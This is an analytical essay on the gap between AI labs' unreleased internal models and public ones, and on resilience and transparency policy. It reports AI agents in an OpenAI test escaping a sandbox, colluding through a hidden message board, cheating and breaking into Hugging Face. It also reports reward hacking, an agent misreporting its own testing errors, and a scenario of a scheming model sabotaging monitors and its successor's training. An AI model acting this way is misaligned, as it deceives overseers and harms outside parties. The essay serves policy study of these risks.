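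The date when outsiders first got access to Mythos Preview has to be inferred from when Anthropic tested it. Anthropic says that whenever it releases a model, it measures how much the model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of about 52 times by April 2026, compared with about three times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If Anthropic ran the test around the time of release, outsiders first got access roughly a month after the poll.

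The wider public got a different model, Fable. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, treats Fable as the public counterpart of Mythos, the model Anthropic could use for its own research. The order of these steps is clearer than how long the public waited, which can't be determined from Anthropic's June account.

Mythos Preview affected even people without access to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and gave it as the leading example of why AI's risks had become undeniable. He has an obvious interest in presenting his own company's model as important. Even so, giving a few outsiders access produced the kind of public evidence a resilience approach depends on, before everyone could use the model.

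OpenAI offers two more cases. For GPT-6 Astra, the only evidence of when internal use began is Willison's guess that employees had access by late August. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying users within days. The company's mathematics model has taken longer. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release that model. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), but this was apparently a different model, since Mills was still calling the mathematics model unreleased a week later.

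| Model | Earliest known use inside | Status outside | Gap in months | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 at the latest | Selected outsiders from about April; Fable for the wider public later | About 1 to the first outsiders; public wait unknown | Developer's statement, with an inferred release date |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some time from July to late August 2026 | Release began on 3 September | Up to 2 | Outsider's estimate |
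| OpenAI's mathematics model | 1 September 2026 | Unreleased on 24 November | At least 2.8 | Developer's statement and news report |
| Anthropic's research Claude | 10 August 2026 at the latest | Unreleased on 24 November | At least 3.5, if the August and November versions are one model | Developer's statement and news report |

If GPT-6.2 Astra were the mathematics model, OpenAI's longest wait would be 2.5 months, so the doubt about its identity hardly matters. A greater problem is that the wait for one model isn't quite the same as the gap between internal and public models, because both kinds improve in the meantime. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and so may have closed part of the gap. But OpenAI also moved its agents to a further-trained version of the mathematics model before the Navier–Stokes run was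 over. The figures in the table could therefore be too high or too low.

The public can learn about a new model long before getting access to it. OpenAI announced its mathematics model one week after putting it to work, because it had a famous theorem to show and, it said, wanted to inform people about the pace of progress. It also had rivals who might publish first. A developer whose new model was very good at finding security holes would have less reason to announce it quickly and some reason to keep it secret.

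### Why a few months can be a lot

The dated cases so far support Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a lead of "at most a few months". They show gaps of two or three and a half months, and none comes close to years. OpenAI's mathematics model will reach the six-month mark in March 2027. If no public model can match it by then, the estimate will be hard to defend.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's estimate of the gap fits unreleased models better than its explanation does. The essay, which was discussing export controls, attributes the short gap to the spread of open-weight models and the access that frontier developers sell, but nobody can download an unreleased model or buy access to it. Competition keeps an unreleased model's lead short, since other developers may soon build and release something as good. Competition has limited these leads until now, but it would stop doing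 so if one company pulled away from the rest, as people who worry about recursive self-improvement expect.

Patel points out that as progress speeds up, the same gap in time becomes a larger gap in capability. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month gap gives the internal model a 1.8-fold lead. If capability doubled every month, the same gap would give it an eightfold lead, and the developer would have to cut the gap to about 25 days to keep the lead at 1.8. Patel instead expects developers to take longer to release models, but that is a forecast about their incentives, and there have been too few waits so far to test it.

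The Riemann hypothesis shows how this gap might look to an outsider. When Anthropic made its announcement in August, it saw no route from its new techniques to a proof. The proof came 102 days later, in November. Someone whose information was three and a half months old would have thought a proof was as remote as ever.

Mathematics exaggerates the effect, though, because a theorem is either proved or not, so a modest gain in ability can turn repeated failure into success. The proof is therefore poor evidence that the model improved suddenly, and Narayanan could still be right that capabilities grow continuously. But the same reasoning makes a small lead less reassuring, because a model 1.8 times as capable as its public rivals may be able to finish a few important tasks that they can't do at all.

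The later evidence does not undermine Kapoor and Narayanan's case for investing in defences, and they never claimed that nothing important could happen in a few months. But it does make their figure a weaker reason to relax. By the time a government learns of a new capability at release, the laboratory may already have used it to prove a theorem, or to do much more.

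## Can a model cause serious harm without being released?

Proving a theorem is harmless, but a model that can do it has other abilities that may be dangerous. Car makers crash-test their cars because the danger begins when somebody drives one. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argued that powerful AI is different, because a developer can endanger people outside the company merely by possessing a model or using it in-house. METR wanted AI developers to take strict precautions early, as scientists who study dangerous pathogens must do long before their work leads to a product.

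It described three routes to harm. Someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training. In April 2025, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues examined two further dangers in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for the evaluation group Apollo Research. A flawed model might help build its successors, and a company, or a few people in it, might gain too much power from a model that nobody else has.

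### Thieves and insiders

Theft of a model's weights is hard to undo. A developer can withdraw a model that customers are misusing or tell its staff to stop using one, but METR points out that the weights can still be stolen when nobody is running the model. Tests before release do little to reduce this risk, because a thief can take the weights earlier. METR concedes that secrecy gives some protection, because thieves are less likely to look for a model they don't know about.

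DNA screening, offline backups and other general defences work against a thief who uses the model as they would against anyone else, but the public has no warning. METR gives the example of a model that makes photorealistic images of anything. People who don't know that it exists are easier to fool because they have less reason to distrust photographs.

An employee who wants to misuse an unreleased model faces fewer obstacles than a thief. Stix and colleagues leave both theft and insider misuse outside their main analysis, but they describe internal models that an insider might exploit. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers also experiment with "helpful-only" versions that comply with every request. Some employees may also be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions, for instance to make it always serve their own interests.

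DNA screening catches a dangerous order whether it comes from an employee or a stranger. Colleagues may also notice the misuse, so whistleblower protection is useful too. Neither measure helps much against an employee who secretly alters the training of the next model so that it, and the models built from it, stay loyal to that employee. There is no suspicious order for a supplier to refuse, and colleagues would have to find the change among a great deal of other code and data. Stix and colleagues mention this possibility only in a footnote.

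### A test that reached other companies

METR's list of routes doesn't include tests that go wrong. METR recommended that developers test earlier, checking for dangerous capabilities at least before many employees started using a model. In July 2026 OpenAI was running such a test to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability, and it ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and the rest of the company.

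The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), they had inferred that it might hold material related to the test, and they took information that raised their scores.

Two models were involved in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Alpöge and Buckmaster used for much of their work on fluids. The other drove most of the intrusion, and OpenAI calls it a "highly capable, internal-only research model" in its technical report. The company had first described it as "pre-release", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. The later wording no longer implies that customers would ever get it.

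*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's test agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account at another service that OpenAI hasn't named. Within OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. That access gives OpenAI reason to worry that professional thieves could steal a model, although the agents did not do so.

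| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to the message board and let the test continue |
| A weekend before 16 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach, without knowing which model was behind it |
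| 19 July | Agents break into OpenAI's own internal systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their findings |

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, 19 days after OpenAI's alarm and about seven weeks after the first sighting. Nobody outside OpenAI learned whose models were responsible until five days later, and by then Hugging Face had gone to the police. Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to come forward because the harm fell far below the threshold in state law. Perhaps the most worrying date is 19 July, when agents were still able to break into OpenAI three days after the public disclosure.

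### What the investigators concluded

Two METR staff, including Cotra, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found a coordinated attack that lasted several days. According to Jackson and Ford's summary of the findings in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board to cheat on the test together, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

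Cotra had told Narayanan a year earlier that misaligned AI systems might cooperate instead of restraining one another. The agents did cooperate on a large scale without being instructed to. But they ran on two models from one company and were all working on the same test, so the case is weak evidence about whether rival companies' models would cooperate.

OpenAI concluded that the models' actions were unintended and came from their attempts to solve the test. It first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later attributed it to misalignment, meaning that when a task was hard, the models resorted to strategies their developers didn't want. The page also calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found.

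Training may have made this behaviour more likely. Sabin reports that in one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some received rewards for it, including an agent that broke into the program it was supposed to recreate and copied the answer.

OpenAI also says that its product safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe, which means that an unreleased model had less supervision than the models on sale. In 2025 Stix and colleagues could only speculate that this would happen. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on Codex, its coding platform, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system without monitoring by default.

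Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's account quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of the staff's, whereas METR's account quotes the models. The omission matters most for 27 June, when employees decided to let the test continue. Without their reasoning, readers can't judge whether they misread the evidence, lacked authority to stop the test or thought such behaviour was normal.

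### Did ordinary defences work?

Hugging Face's defenses partly worked. The company didn't keep the agents out, but it noticed the attack, reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and warned the public. It did all this without knowing that the attack came from a test at OpenAI.

Access to open-weight models, one of the gradualists' more controversial measures, also helped. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes how Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. The defenders didn't need a model as good as the attacker's to work out what had happened, but the incident doesn't show whether they would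 have needed one to stop the attack in progress.

Hugging Face is a technology company whose engineers can run their own AI model in an emergency. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The incident shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but its immediate consequences were too limited to make it an example of a catastrophe.

### Should everyone assume that models will escape?

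Narayanan thinks safety should start from the assumption that every model can escape, and the record of 2026 supports him. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also broken into real systems during testing. The OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that nobody could patch every hole a creative AI might find.

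Security engineers have long made this assumption. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) explains that browser makers expect attackers to get through a sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. He blames OpenAI for testing a model trained to find security flaws in a sandbox that wasn't designed for hostile code. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems, made a similar criticism to Booth. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their critical systems from the internet, and OpenAI had not done so. A developer could isolate a model this strictly for a test, but could hardly do so with a model that it wants its engineers to use all day.

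Narayanan's assumption can be read as advice to developers to build more barriers, or to everyone else to prepare for those barriers to fail. Horatau's criticism concerns only the developer. Both kinds of preparation are sensible, but the second takes more work. OpenAI could have stopped one test on 27 June, whereas every company that its agents might attack would have to harden its servers. If a government relied only on that hardening, those companies would bear the cost of the developer's carelessness.

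People can also expect an escape without knowing when one has happened. Until 21 July, other possible targets knew that an automated attacker was active but not that it came from OpenAI, so they didn't know they could ask the company for help.

Narayanan also argues that a society which prevents every small failure gets no practice in dealing with failure. The Hugging Face attack provided such practice, and the harm was bearable. OpenAI paused some model work, delayed the release of Astra and set out to strengthen its research systems. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation. Other security teams now know that commercial models may refuse to help them during an attack.

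But OpenAI already had smaller failures to learn from in May and June, and it let the test go on. It admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Outsiders couldn't learn from those failures because they didn't know about them. The employee who spoke to Booth said that the attack looked like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. When small failures happen in a laboratory, Narayanan's argument therefore depends on disclosure.

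The models were also practising. When training rewards an agent for getting round an obstacle, a small failure that nobody corrects can make the next one more likely. It is reasonable to tolerate failures when something keeps them small, such as a weak model or strict limits on what it can reach. But nobody had chosen to keep this failure small, and the damage at Hugging Face was limited partly because of where the agents happened to look for their answers.

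### A flaw that passes to the next model

A model can do damage without escaping if it helps to build its successor. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which training rewards the wrong behaviour and leaves a model with a goal its developers didn't intend. The model behaves well enough to earn their trust, so they let it write code, run experiments and manage more of the research. It could then use that access to alter the training of the next model, weaken the systems that monitor it or sabotage safety research. The next model inherits the flaw and takes over the work. Researchers use the term "scheming" for a model strategically hiding its aims in this way.

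Speed makes the flaw harder to catch. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that developers can match last year's performance with a third of the computing power. They then imagine that a model automates enough research to raise the yearly factor from three to nine. The time *t*, in years, that the company needs for a normal year's progress is given by

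9^*t* = 3,

so *t* is half a year. They call this a tripling of the rate of progress, but in calendar time progress only doubles. Research that really ran three times as fast would make algorithms 27 times as efficient in a year and fit a normal year's progress into four months. Even a doubling would halve the time that engineers have to examine each model before its replacement arrives, and the scenario becomes worse if each new model speeds up the work further.

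There is much less evidence for this route than for accidents. When Stix and colleagues wrote, researchers had seen models scheme only in controlled tests, and not very competently. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing a long-term plan. Their training is evidence for the first step, in which rewards encourage behaviour that nobody wanted. On 19 July a different internal model, in a separate test, found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator rights. This is a faint hint of how one model's misbehaviour can affect another, although the earlier agents did not pass on a flaw to the later model.

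Ordinary network defence might weaken an attack that a compromised successor later makes, but the flaw would remain in every copy of the model, including those that customers use. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about brittleness when many applications depend on one model applies especially here. Only people with access to the training process can find the cause before release. Stix and colleagues therefore want developers to test a model for scheming before using it internally, and to give a dedicated team and an oversight board control over that use.

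### Power without an accident

Resilience measures have least to offer against concentration of power, because it can happen without any prior failure, while the model works exactly as its developer wants. Stix and colleagues imagine a company whose AI workforce can outcompete human businesses in almost any sector, while governments come to depend on its models for strategic work. They also imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers using a private model to seize power. A traditional coup needs many people, some of whom may refuse or tell others. If AI did most of the work, the plotters would need fewer people, and whistleblower protections would help less because fewer employees would know about the plot.

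Outsiders would have more clues than the report suggests. It argues that they might get no warning, since a company could make rapid progress through better software without buying unusual amounts of hardware. But Willison inferred the internal use of a new model from a chart of AI spending, although he couldn't confirm it. To turn a capability into money or influence, a company also has to sell something, trade or lobby, and journalists and competition authorities can observe the effects even if they don't know the cause.

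A free press and competent regulators still matter, but they can't give rivals a capability that a developer keeps to itself. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open release as a way to spread control over AI, but it can't do this either, because nobody else can publish a model that only its developer has. For now, the main protection is competition, which keeps a developer's lead to a few months. A private monopoly or a coup would probably need a much longer lead, or much faster progress during a short one.

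## Would developers keep their best models inside, and would the outside world still have time to adapt?

A developer could lengthen its lead by not selling its best models. In 2025 Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about whether companies would do this, and about how suddenly everyone else would feel the effects. Cotra feared companies would use AI mainly for AI research, so that its effects on the rest of the world would arrive late and all at once. Narayanan thought AI systems would have to learn much of what they need through real-world use, and that society would change gradually whatever happened inside the companies.

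### Two arguments about where AI learns

Cotra's argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Developers regard a fully general AI system as "the grand prize" and put only enough effort into products to keep investors interested.
2. They can train such a system mostly on data that is easy to collect, from games, code, simulations and their own employees' use of AI.
3. What the system learns this way carries over to messier work. After ten million rounds of video games, it might need only 10,000 real examples to learn a lawyer's job, instead of ten million.
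4. Developers use the system first for AI research, which speeds up progress, so the whole change could take just a few years.
5. The public therefore sees mediocre products until developers turn the system to other work, and then feels the effects all at once.

Narayanan's argument starts from the workplace.

1. An AI system has to learn much of a job inside real organisations that are doing that job.
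2. Mistakes there can be expensive, so people hand over work cautiously and the learning takes time. A research tool that writes a poor report does little damage, but a shopping agent can waste its owner's money.
3. A developer that withholds its models therefore deprives them of much of what they need to learn.
4. Even when a capable system is available, people reorganise their work gradually. As AI takes over some tasks, jobs shift towards the tasks it can't do.
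5. The effects on the rest of the world will therefore be gradual, probably over decades, no matter what happens inside AI companies.

The sharpest disagreement is about transfer, which is how well a skill learned in one setting carries over to another. Cotra hoped Narayanan was right that transfer is limited. If AI needed billions of examples for each job, she said, the worst harms would first appear in smaller forms, and people would have many chances to respond. Narayanan accepted that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would be evidence against his view.

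### Slow adoption does not contain an internal danger

Narayanan's conclusion rests on two claims that people often confuse. The first is that developers can't make a model much more capable unless people outside the company use it. For example, a carmaker might be unable to perfect a self-driving car without using it on public roads. The second is that society takes years to reorganise around a capable model once it is on sale, as a hospital might spend three years approving software that already works.

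Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on the claim about society when they write that people needn't "fret as much about the speed of capability development". They also point out that capability predicts social effects poorly. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI in 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that his predictions about society were not even in the right direction overall. That is a good reason to prefer adaptation to prediction, but it doesn't show that social effects will be slow.

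Suppose the claim about society is true and the claim about developers is false. A company builds a very capable model in private while hospitals, banks and schools carry on much as before. Employment figures barely move, so anyone watching the economy for warning signs concludes that there is plenty of time. But a thief could steal the model, or the model could pass on a flaw to its successor, before any hospital had bought it. For example, an OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face's servers even though it was not for sale and Hugging Face could not have adopted it.

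Cotra and Narayanan could both be right, since they were answering different questions. As Cotra explained it, Narayanan was asking when AI will have changed "every" job, which depends on the most cautious employers in the most heavily regulated professions. She was asking where "some" explosive consequence might happen first, and people who use AI to do harm don't wait for a regulator's approval.

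Withholding could also make adoption less gradual. Organisations are slow to adopt AI partly because they are cautious and partly because the products don't work well enough. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the group has partly automated one of them, making basic charts, now that Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try. If a developer kept all its half-working versions to itself and then sold one that worked, only caution would hold customers back. Hospitals are much more cautious than a small research group, so Narayanan's "decades" is more convincing for medicine than for software.

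### What a developer gains by keeping a model

The greatest attraction of keeping the best models inside is faster research. As Stix and colleagues explain, AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable employees. If a model could do their work, a company with hundreds of researchers might have the equivalent of tens of millions, and the income from selling access could look small by comparison. Selling access would also let rivals use the model in their own research, and even announcing the model might make them speed up.

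Patel adds that releasing a model takes a lot of work, which slows research. A company has to build misuse filters, design an interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model in skills its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Patel worries about public reaction too. He thinks AI is a year or two away from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish, although labour data show no sign that it has done so yet. If each release threatened another group of workers, companies might fear a government crackdown that they could avoid by using their models in private.

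Above all, Patel argues, a company will earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of today's AI. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes him supporting this with figures from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own use made up roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. By the letter's estimate, more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude.

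These are an investor's estimates, but they suggest that Anthropic increasingly values Claude as a research tool. Heavy internal use doesn't show that the company is withholding models, because employees may be using the ones customers can buy. OpenAI may have similar priorities. On a podcast, OpenAI's Noam Brown reportedly ranked AI that does AI research well above models that sell, according to a post reproduced in the introduction to Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

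Companies may gain less from concentrating on self-improvement than they expect. Naam calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If he is right, a developer that gave up sales to concentrate on the loop would be making a bad bet. But companies act on their own forecasts, so a belief in a runaway loop could lead them to withhold models even if it is mistaken.

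Some employees want to withhold models for safety's sake. Mills reports a debate within Anthropic, OpenAI and the wider research community about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. Patel disputes that this would be safer, so he proposes requiring developers to release a model publicly before it helps to build its successor. Outsiders would have difficulty telling why a company kept a model private, since it might do so either to protect the public or to protect its lead.

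Developers have kept models internal for long periods before. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. OpenAI also finished its speech generator Voice Engine in late 2022 but didn't make it public until early 2024, a delay that Stix and colleagues praise as cautious. The longest documented wait among the 2026 cases is about three and a half months so far, which counts against Patel's forecast that waits will lengthen. But the shorter wait is less reassuring when measured in capability, because models now improve faster. At METR's doubling time for models since 2019, six months gave a capability lead of about 1.9 times, while three and a half months at the current doubling time gives a lead of about 2.0.

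### What a developer gives up

Revenue is the obvious reason to release a model. Better models take more and more computing power to build, and customers help to pay for it. Anthropic is now a listed company, so its shareholders will also notice if sales stall. In November it released new versions of its strongest models at a lower price and offered a faster mode at a higher price (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the minimum effort on products that Cotra described. Narayanan told her in 2025 that companies had been forced, perhaps reluctantly, to work much harder on products than they had hoped.

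A developer can do without revenue for a while if its investors are patient. Stix and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build "one product: a safe superintelligence". They infer that it will keep every earlier model to itself. A company that has already bought many chips and promised investors rapid growth has less freedom to withhold its models.

Customers also provide feedback and examples of real work. If Narayanan is right about transfer, a developer that withholds its models will fall behind rivals that learn from customers, but if Cotra is right, it will lose little. Recruitment is probably a weaker reason to release models. Some researchers want the public to use what they build, but others would join a company because it had a secret model better than anything on sale.

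Developers can release a model while restricting who can use its full capabilities. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mills reports that some people would go further and keep the most capable models inside the companies while selling products for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders would then see some of the results but couldn't test the model directly.

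For now, competition and the need for money give both companies good reasons to keep releasing models. These reasons would weaken if one company got so far ahead that it no longer feared its rivals and could raise money based on its research. Cotra said she was imagining something between full secrecy and full deployment. Partial release would fit that description even if products kept improving.

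### Narayanan's tests at the end of 2026

During the conversation, Narayanan named several observations that would change his mind. The table gives the four that late-2026 evidence bears on most directly.

| Observation | State of the evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A general assistant that works out of the box in 2025 or 2026 | Partly met: assistants are on sale, but their reliability is unproven |
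| An agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if slow and expensive | Not met, though extra spending now improves the results |
| A real-world skill learned purely or mostly in a laboratory | Arguably met for hacking, unproven for work that involves dealing with people |
| Broad authority for AI inside AI companies | Partly met: agents do a great deal of work, but there is little public evidence that they control teams or budgets |

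Cotra asked Narayanan about a general assistant that could send emails and book flights, and that worked well enough for him to want to use it. He said this would "definitely be a big shift". In 2025 such agents were unreliable and expensive, lacked context and were vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. If developers solved all these problems within a year or two, even for one application, his assessment would change significantly.

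Companies now sell personal agents that can send email and make purchases. This counts against Cotra as well as Narayanan, because she worried that developers would put off building a great personal assistant until better AI made the job easy. But the fact that these agents are on sale doesn't settle whether they work well enough. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes Anthropic's public model as "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He found its remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or invented facts. They may also be harder for users to catch.

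Epoch AI's tests help show what "almost" means. It grades models by the standards it applies to its employees, and it could safely hand over a task only if a model scored 100 per cent. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues still counted this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

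Newer models did better, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. These results show that a very capable model can still need someone to check its work. Planning research is harder than booking a flight, though, so the results don't show that personal assistants fail at ordinary errands.

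Narayanan said an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding would be "super convincing" even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen no evidence that more computing power alone could make agents reliable.

The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animation and data analysis, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

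Success rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5 to 58.7 per cent. An agent that always succeeds on the same two fifths of projects is already useful, because clients can learn which work to give it, but one that succeeds unpredictably is much less useful. Both could get the same overall score, which is why Narayanan wanted researchers to measure reliability separately from capability.

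Part of the improvement came from spending more. In July a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending faulty work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety concluded that, with this loop, a bigger budget produced better work. Fable 5 had a limit of $150 per project, against $50 for the other models, so part of its lead came from its larger budget.

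Cotra suspected that models were unreliable mainly because they were bad at noticing and correcting their own mistakes, and that once they became good at it, reliability could improve quickly across many tasks. They were not yet good at it in July. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges in place of human ones, the AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. GPT-5.5 had also submitted fake renderings for a 3D modelling project, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model. Epoch AI found in November that models preferred their own work to better work by people. The rise to 41.3 per cent is fast enough to take Cotra's prediction seriously, but it could also have come from many separate improvements.

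Narayanan would be most convinced by an experiment that developed a real-world ability purely or mostly in a laboratory. He suggested driving a car, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

The Hugging Face attack comes close to meeting this test for a skill he didn't list. The model behind most of the intrusion was for internal research only, yet it worked against a real company's defences. Hacking is unusually easy to practise in a laboratory, because a computer can simulate the target and give immediate feedback on whether the break-in worked. The people involved in a wedding, such as the bride's mother, are much harder to simulate convincingly, so the attack is little evidence about wedding planning. It still matters for resilience, because a model can hack people who never agreed to adopt it.

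Even this evidence is uncertain, because OpenAI had sold earlier models for years and may have trained the research model partly on what it learned from customers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch before release, but the same doubt applies because they were upgrades of models the public already used. Cotra pointed out in 2025 that nobody can measure transfer without knowing what a model was trained on, and outsiders generally don't know. Narayanan suggested testing whether a model can become fluent in a new language from a phrasebook, but this has the same problem because the testers must be sure the language wasn't in the training data.

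Cotra's proposed look inside AI companies would show whether AI systems were gaining authority over people and money. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial view. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts, while junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring.

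An agent can work all night without having much authority, because an employee set the task and will check the result in the morning. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement in candidates, which suggests that they still expect people to make decisions. But checking agents' work has become difficult. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many instead build tools to monitor the agents.

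Narayanan welcomed the human bottleneck in his September 2026 note, but it is valuable only if people use it to intervene, and OpenAI's employees did not intervene on 27 June.

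## What transparency and reporting rules do gradualists propose?

Nobody outside OpenAI could have intervened on 27 June, because nobody outside knew about the alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor now want companies to share that kind of information quickly, but their first proposals, in April 2025, mainly concerned AI that people already use. By September 2026, Narayanan was recommending that governments regulate one way of developing AI.

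### Evidence about AI in use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that policymakers can reduce uncertainty about AI. They recommend funding research on questions that capability tests can't answer, such as how attackers use AI in practice, which researchers know very little about. They also want governments to tell researchers which findings would help governments make decisions, and they recommend joint projects between researchers with opposing views.

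Research can't uncover everything, so Narayanan and Kapoor proposed evidence-seeking policies that would give the public more information about AI's uses, risks and failures. They pointed to their 2023 call for generative AI companies to publish transparency reports, a 2020 US order on how federal agencies use AI, and a copyright decision that gave security researchers more freedom to look for flaws. All of these concern technology in use outside the company that built it. They also recommended audits and transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, which could cover an unreleased model. But they wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant" to AI's effects on society, so a regulator who followed their reasoning would have had little reason to start with the laboratory.

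A regulator could still ask for laboratory results as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evidence-based policy can draw on simulations, projections and research by the companies closest to the technology, as well as records of past harm.

Narayanan went further the same month, when he welcomed Cotra's plan to let outsiders see how companies use AI internally. He asked people who want to restrict open models why they were campaigning for that heavier measure if they couldn't win this lighter one. In the same conversation, he and Cotra discussed whether companies might develop systems in secret to make larger profits later. Narayanan thought this unlikely but said he would support transparency rules that revealed whether it was happening.

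### The statement with the authors of AI 2027

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. One of them is Kokotajlo, the forecaster whose technical predictions Narayanan and Kapoor had praised. In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find hardly any. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors set out what they agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

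Three of its eleven points concern disclosure. The eighth would require frontier developers to be transparent about their safety measures and publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. It also calls for stronger whistleblower protections, legal protection for independent researchers, and regular evaluations by independent auditors. The auditors would examine systems during training and at its end, so they would see even models that are never sold.

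Under the ninth point, governments would hire enough technical experts to follow the industry. They would help evaluate models and would coordinate the response when someone other than an AI company has to build a defence.

The eleventh point deals directly with unreleased models. All five signatories agreed that rapid gains in secret would be dangerous and "potentially catastrophic", because secrecy would obstruct oversight and coordination. They wanted several kinds of information to reach the public quickly:

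- the latest trends in capability
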